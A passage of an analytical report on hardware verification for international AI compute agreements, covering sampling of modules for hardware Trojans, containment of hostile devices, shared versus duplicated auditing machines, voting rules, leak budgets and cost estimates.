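The host does not know the pattern, so it could notice only that the noise power has risen by one part in a million. Detecting a rise that small would take about two trillion readings, or more than three weeks of measurement at the same speed. The host would also need a clean module for comparison, and would have to know that module's normal noise just as precisely.

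Shielding and filtering are therefore a better use of the host's money than ever more sensitive searches for covert channels. A filter on the power line weakens every signal in its frequency range, including patterns the host has never thought of. The host still has to identify the kinds of physical signal that could get out, but it does not have to guess how a spy would encode data in them.

### Destroying a sample

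Since the most thorough examinations destroy the module, the host can examine only some of the modules and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose a manufacturer delivers *N* modules, *b* of them bad, and the host picks *k* at random to take apart. The chance that it picks no bad module is

C(*N* − *b*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*N*, *k*) again counts the ways to choose *k* modules out of *N*. If the host takes apart 100 of 1,000 modules, it has a 96% chance of finding at least one of 30 bad ones, but only a 10% chance of finding a single bad one. To find that one with 95% probability, it would have to destroy 950.

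Sampling works much better for the inspector than for the host, because a host that trains a forbidden model has to break the rules in many slices of traffic, while a spy may need only one bad module on the right link to pick up the key and leak it.

The host can improve its odds by ordering many more modules than it needs and choosing at random which to install. If it installs *m* of the modules left after the destructive checks, the attacker succeeds only if the checks miss every bad module and at least one of them goes into service. The probability of this is

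[C(*N* − *b*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)] × [1 − C(*N* − *k* − *b*, *m*) / C(*N* − *k*, *m*)].

If the attacker includes more bad modules, one is more likely to go into service, but the host is also more likely to discover the plot. The table shows the attacker's best choice when the host orders 1,000 modules and destroys 100 to examine them, assuming examination always detects a bad one.

| Modules installed | Best number of bad modules for the attacker | Attacker's chance of success |
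|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 90% |
| 100 | 6 | 27% |
| 10 | 9 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 9 | 0.39% |

The host benefits most where it needs only a few devices, such as the one that combines all the modules' findings into a single daily answer. It can keep the spare units as replacements if it stores them securely and again picks at random when it needs one.

The choice must come after delivery, and nobody may swap the chosen module afterwards. The manufacturer must also be unable to predict which unit will go where. If an inspector worries that the host would choose a unit it had secretly altered, the two can use a joint coin flip to make the choice random for both.

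The quality of the examination is a more serious limit. Puschner and colleagues found only 70% of the changes on their 28-nanometre chip. If the examination detects the same share of bad modules, the attacker's chance in the last row rises from 0.39% to about 0.55%. If it cannot detect the Trojan at all, the attacker can alter every module and is certain to succeed. Random selection therefore protects the host only against Trojans that the host could find by taking a module apart.

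Buying ordinary parts without telling the seller what they are for extends the same idea to the supply chain. Yan and Glaser report that American laboratories combined this "blind-buying" with random selection when they built an attribute system between 2005 and 2008. An attacker would have had to alter a large share of the parts on the open market to have a good chance of getting one into the instrument, and other customers might have noticed the changes. The method works less well for specialised parts with few buyers, because the seller can guess who the customer is.

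### Proving a device clean or containing a hostile one

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines the threats from design through manufacture and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips where a successful attack would do the most damage. Neutral verification bodies could inspect factories that keep their processes secret, and manufacturers could share data in ways that protect their secrets.

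Flashbots, an organisation that studies trusted hardware, is more optimistic. It considers a verifiable supply chain "within reach" because researchers have already worked on many of the pieces. Nobody has yet combined those pieces into a process that two rival states accept. Even with a good process, the host could not be certain that its module is clean, and it could not estimate the probability with much confidence because it does not know which Trojans its examinations would miss.

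The alternative is to treat the module as hostile and contain it, as Cankaya and colleagues do. The host then has to check the metal enclosure, the power filter, the one-way link for questions and the re-timer on the outgoing line, instead of learning what every transistor in the module does. Most of these parts are simple, and the host can build them itself, so it can trust them without taking a rival's hardware apart.

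The host also cannot prove with certainty that containment leaves no unguarded way out. Cankaya and colleagues think that blocking every last bit is "likely futile", though they are discussing a host that smuggles data past the inspector. But the host can measure how much a wall or filter weakens a signal, and can add a second layer if the first is too weak. It has no comparable way to measure how many Trojans its experts have overlooked.

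Inspection is still worthwhile, because a leak then requires both a hostile module and a gap in the containment. If random selection leaves a 0.39% chance that the module is hostile, and the containment has a 5% chance of failing, the combined risk is about 0.02%, assuming the two failures are independent. But a capable rival would study the containment first and build a module to exploit its weakest point, so the host should not let the module's manufacturer supply the enclosure or learn exactly how it works.

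## One shared module or separate devices that check each other

Researchers disagree about how rival states should respond to the limits of chip inspection. Petrie and Aarne, like Baker and colleagues, think both sides could trust a simple, open device if both examined it. Naci Cankaya, who led the gateway design, thinks rivals should stop looking for a chip that both can trust. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper for MIRI, Cankaya recommends that each side trust only its own processors and that the two share only passive parts both can inspect, such as optical splitters, data diodes and metal enclosures.

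### The argument for a shared module

Petrie and Aarne argue that a separate guarantee processor would be much easier to audit than an AI chip, because it can be smaller, simpler and slower and need not contain trade secrets. The host also never has to send its data to another machine for checking.

Baker and colleagues add that the parties could attach mutually vetted devices to existing AI chips that neither side trusts. They count such devices among six largely independent layers of verification. If one layer fails, the inspector can rely on the others, but the host gets no such backup because every additional foreign device could also leak its secrets.

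How simple the module can be depends on its job. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to keep up with one of the 192 main computing units in Nvidia's Blackwell chip, so it can recompute samples of the chip's work. They would accept a slower one, but a processor near that speed is much harder to examine than a 6502 or a circuit of 500 separate parts.

They also argue that the system does not have to be perfectly secure, as long as getting around it is not worthwhile. This standard suits the inspector better than the host because, as they point out, compromising a single device might be enough to steal confidential data. They concede that a state that helps to design the module could plant subtle flaws in it, such as an enclosure vulnerable to one type of laser attack.

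### The argument against it

Cankaya notes that three decades of work on warhead inspection produced no mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely minimal chips. Both sides would also have to trust more than the main processor, because a network tap needs a signal-processing chip to turn pulses of light into bits. Securing the supply chain for such parts takes years even when only one government has to trust them, but Cankaya wants a system that states could deploy within weeks or months.

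The working paper also cites the dopant Trojan. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* objected that analyzing the chip's random numbers would expose the Trojan, but the generator that Becker's team altered passed such tests.

Passive parts such as splitters are much easier to check because they contain no logic. Cankaya suggests making them easy to swap while the system is running, so that either side can pull one out without warning and take it to a laboratory.

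Cankaya's rule is hard to follow, however, because it lets each party rely only on chips that it made and assembled at home. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's AI chips, so even an American host would struggle to follow the rule for its most powerful machines. A country without chip factories could not follow it at all.

The two camps partly agree. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), from the flexHEG series, considers "redundant or adversarial designs" as well as a jointly built one, and suggests that different components may need different approaches. Cankaya and colleagues accept that transparent designs and supply chains could create mutual trust in some components. They would welcome this as an extra defence but do not want to depend on it. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya says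 that a tap's logic could be simple enough to inspect physically if the tap only collects evidence and other machines check compliance.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much work the jointly trusted part must do. Two rivals might come to trust a circuit that compares a few bits, but there is little reason to expect them to trust a processor that recomputes AI workloads.

### How the paired machines work

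Cankaya's design puts at least three small groups of computers in the auditing environment, a sealed room on the host's site. The host trusts one group, the inspector trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. The groups use computers from different supply chains and run different software. Splitters give every group identical copies of the inspector's request and the host's matching traffic. The host also supplies a manifest listing what each stretch of traffic contains. Each group carries out the whole audit separately, and a result leaves the room only if all the verdicts agree.

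If nothing looks suspicious, the result might just repeat the hashes the inspector asked about. Otherwise, it could point to the hashes of the suspicious traffic.

A computer that can rerun a large AI model is too complex for its owner to secure fully, even if the owner built it. Cankaya therefore divides each party's machine into a small controller, which the owner trusts, and a powerful executor, which nobody has to trust. Suppose the host claims in its records that its model produced a certain long list of internal numbers from a certain conversation. The controller gives the executor the model and the conversation but withholds the list. The executor runs the model and returns its own list, and the controller compares the two.

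An executor with access to the expected numbers could return them without doing the computation, so it must be cut off from anyone who knows them. It then has to run the computation correctly, provided the answer is hard to guess. A random guess at a yes-or-no answer would be right half the time.

The split also helps the host, because the inspector no longer needs a powerful machine of its own in the room. Cankaya and colleagues suggest repeating computations on untrusted hardware of the same type that the host uses. If the host supplied that hardware, the inspector's controller would be the only part of the pair the host had to treat as hostile. The controller would still have access to plaintext, because it passes the data to the executor.

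*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* cites TrustGuard as a precedent. In TrustGuard, a small "sentry" repeats a larger processor's arithmetic and checks every output before releasing it. The prototype sentry's design has 3,543 lines of hardware code, about a quarter as many as the certificate-signing device verified with Parfait. But TrustGuard relies on a single sentry that everyone trusts, and rival states don't have one.

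### Full agreement or a majority vote

Petrie and Aarne propose a different use of duplication within the flexHEG. Three guarantee processors from different manufacturers would run the same instructions, compare their outputs and vote on what to do if they disagreed.

Let *a*, *b* and *c* stand for the verdicts of three machines, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the parties treat silence as a "no", the two rules for releasing a "yes" are

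full agreement: *a* AND *b* AND *c*

majority: (*a* AND *b*) OR (*a* AND *c*) OR (*b* AND *c*).

Either rule needs only a few logic gates, which the parties could build from parts large enough to see. The rules differ in what a malicious machine can do. In the table, the host's own machine is honest.

| Rule | If one foreign machine is malicious | If both foreign machines are malicious |
|---|---|---|
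| Full agreement | It can block a "yes" but cannot force one | They can block a "yes" but cannot force one |
| Majority | It cannot change the answer | They can choose the answer |

Majority voting helps the host because a single malicious machine cannot affect the answer and so cannot use it to send a message, provided that no record of the split vote leaves the room. If all the machines must agree, the same machine can block a "yes" at any time, and the inspector will notice. But majority voting also removes the host's veto. If the third party secretly works for the inspector, their two machines can gradually leak a key through the daily answers, as a single unguarded module could.

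The best rule for the host would release a "yes" whenever the host's machine and at least one other produced a "yes". No single foreign machine could then change a correct answer, and the host would keep its veto. The inspector would probably reject this rule, because the inspector would lose its veto, and the host and the third party could together approve a forbidden workload.

Petrie and Aarne warn that using several processors may also increase the risk that a single compromised one sabotages the AI chip. This risk is greatest when the processors sit on the chip's data path. It is much smaller when they are in a separate auditing room, where a faulty machine can only delay an audit.

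### What duplication does for the host's secrets

Comparing outputs limits what the inspector's machine can send, but not what data it can access. If that machine decrypts a sample of traffic, it holds the host's data and the key to that sample. It cannot send the key as an answer, because the host's machine would produce a different answer and block the inspector's. But a hidden radio would bypass the comparison, and only the shielding around the room could stop its signal. Full duplication with a third party exposes the host's plaintext to two foreign machines instead of one.

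Cankaya acknowledges that a leak of even a few bits could matter, because the inspector's programmable machines work directly on model weights and customer data. The room therefore needs stricter protection than the rest of the data centre. It might hold as few as three racks of equipment, which makes extreme precautions practical. With the flexHEG, the host in the running example would have guarantee processors beside ten thousand chips and would have to shield the whole hall to the same standard.

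*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes committing to encrypted traffic. This keeps plaintext away from the taps without any duplication, but the machines in the auditing room still have to read the samples.

A mismatch between the machines also sends a signal. No verdict leaves the room, but the inspector can see that none has arrived. Cankaya's paper counts each deliberate fault as a leak of one bit and recommends a budget for faults. This figure is too low if the machine can choose which audit to spoil. Suppose the room issues a separate verdict for each of 300 samples a day, or 109,500 a year. Three deliberate faults can then carry about

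log₂ C(109,500, 3) ≈ 48 bits,

compared with 23 bits if the room gives one verdict a day. The host should therefore insist on a single combined verdict.

The host knows when its machine's output differs from the inspector's, but it cannot easily prove which was wrong. A third machine whose output matches the host's gives it some evidence. Accidental faults make the problem harder, because deliberate ones can be mistaken for them. One commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* argued that repeating a result exactly depends on every library, compiler and data pipeline, so any software update could break it. After Cankaya pointed out that common programs already give exactly repeatable results, the commenter dropped the objection for running models but not for training them, where each step depends on the ones before.

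The working paper relies on deterrence for much of its security. Following the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, it assumes that an attacker who wants to stay hidden will hold back if

(chance of detection) × (cost of getting caught) > (expected gain).

Like sampling, deterrence protects the inspector better than the host, because a spy may need to succeed only once. Cankaya also concedes that attackers can secretly practise on a replica and use only the methods that work reliably.

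### Flaws that rival machines share

Duplication helps most when the machines fail independently. If three machines each have an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three are compromised is one in a million. An additional 0.1% chance of a single flaw that compromises all three would raise that risk to about one in a thousand.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

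Twenty-three of the programs gave the right output in more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. In some tests, as many as eight failed at once. Programmers working separately had found the same parts of the problem difficult, and some had made equivalent mistakes.

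The students made honest errors in ordinary software, so the experiment does not measure the risk from hostile hardware. Engineers from rival states might also differ more in their methods than students do. But the random tests made shared failures look rarer than they would be in an attack, because an attacker chooses inputs deliberately and can keep reusing one that defeats several machines.

The host and the inspector are unlikely to conspire, so a flaw shared by their machines is the greater danger. The inspector already controls its own machine. If all three machines must agree before a result is released, the inspector has to defeat both the host's machine and the third party's to release a false one. Splitters send every input to all three, so a carefully written test could attack those two at once if they run the same vulnerable code.

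The machines have to produce identical results to the last bit, which is easiest if they share the software that imitates the AI chip's rounding. They may also run the same check program, in which case a mistake in it will give the same wrong answer on every machine. Cankaya asks for independently sourced parts and as little common code as possible, but there is little experience with this. SAFER PATH, an earlier design that the working paper cites, relies on physically different processors to defeat hardware Trojans, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on a single chip.

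The host can reduce this risk by doing the final comparison on a different machine from the one that runs the inspector's programs. The host's small controller should accept only a verdict in a fixed format and check any list of suspicious hashes against the host's own records. A stolen key disguised as a hash would then not match any record.

### Cost and readiness by late 2026

| | Shared module (flexHEG) | Separate devices |
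|---|---|---|
| Development | $10 million to $100 million for a version compatible with leading AI chips | A few months' work by a small engineering team for a demonstration gateway |
| Acceptable extra cost | 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it | Below 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, ideally below 1% |
| Time to deploy | Two to four years if integration is easy | Weeks or months, as a target |
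| Built so far | A prototype that measures a chip's power use | A software simulation of the gateway and some separate components |

These figures favour separate devices more than they should. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of a whole system, including automatic checks of complicated workloads. Cankaya and colleagues estimate only the cost of a demonstration of the gateway, leaving out the auditing rooms, their shielding and the software for repeating computations.

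Separate devices can be deployed sooner, because the parties can fit them to existing data centres using parts that are mostly already on sale. Petrie and Aarne's module could also be an add-on, perhaps replacing the network card that connects each AI chip to the others. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if chip makers had to build the module into new products instead, it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years for those products to displace older chips in the most advanced AI work.

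Neither camp had reported a test of a complete system by late 2026. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both on-chip features and external devices until research makes substantial progress. In the other camp, Cankaya has a program that reproduces the exact rounding of a four-billion-parameter model, but has not yet made it efficient. The engineering firm Amodo Design is studying whether optical splitters work reliably at the speeds of the fastest links in AI data centres.

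For the host, the most worrying gaps are in the connections between the machines. Cankaya's paper leaves open how to install the foreign computers securely and how to power them, even though a power cable is one way they could leak the data they have read.
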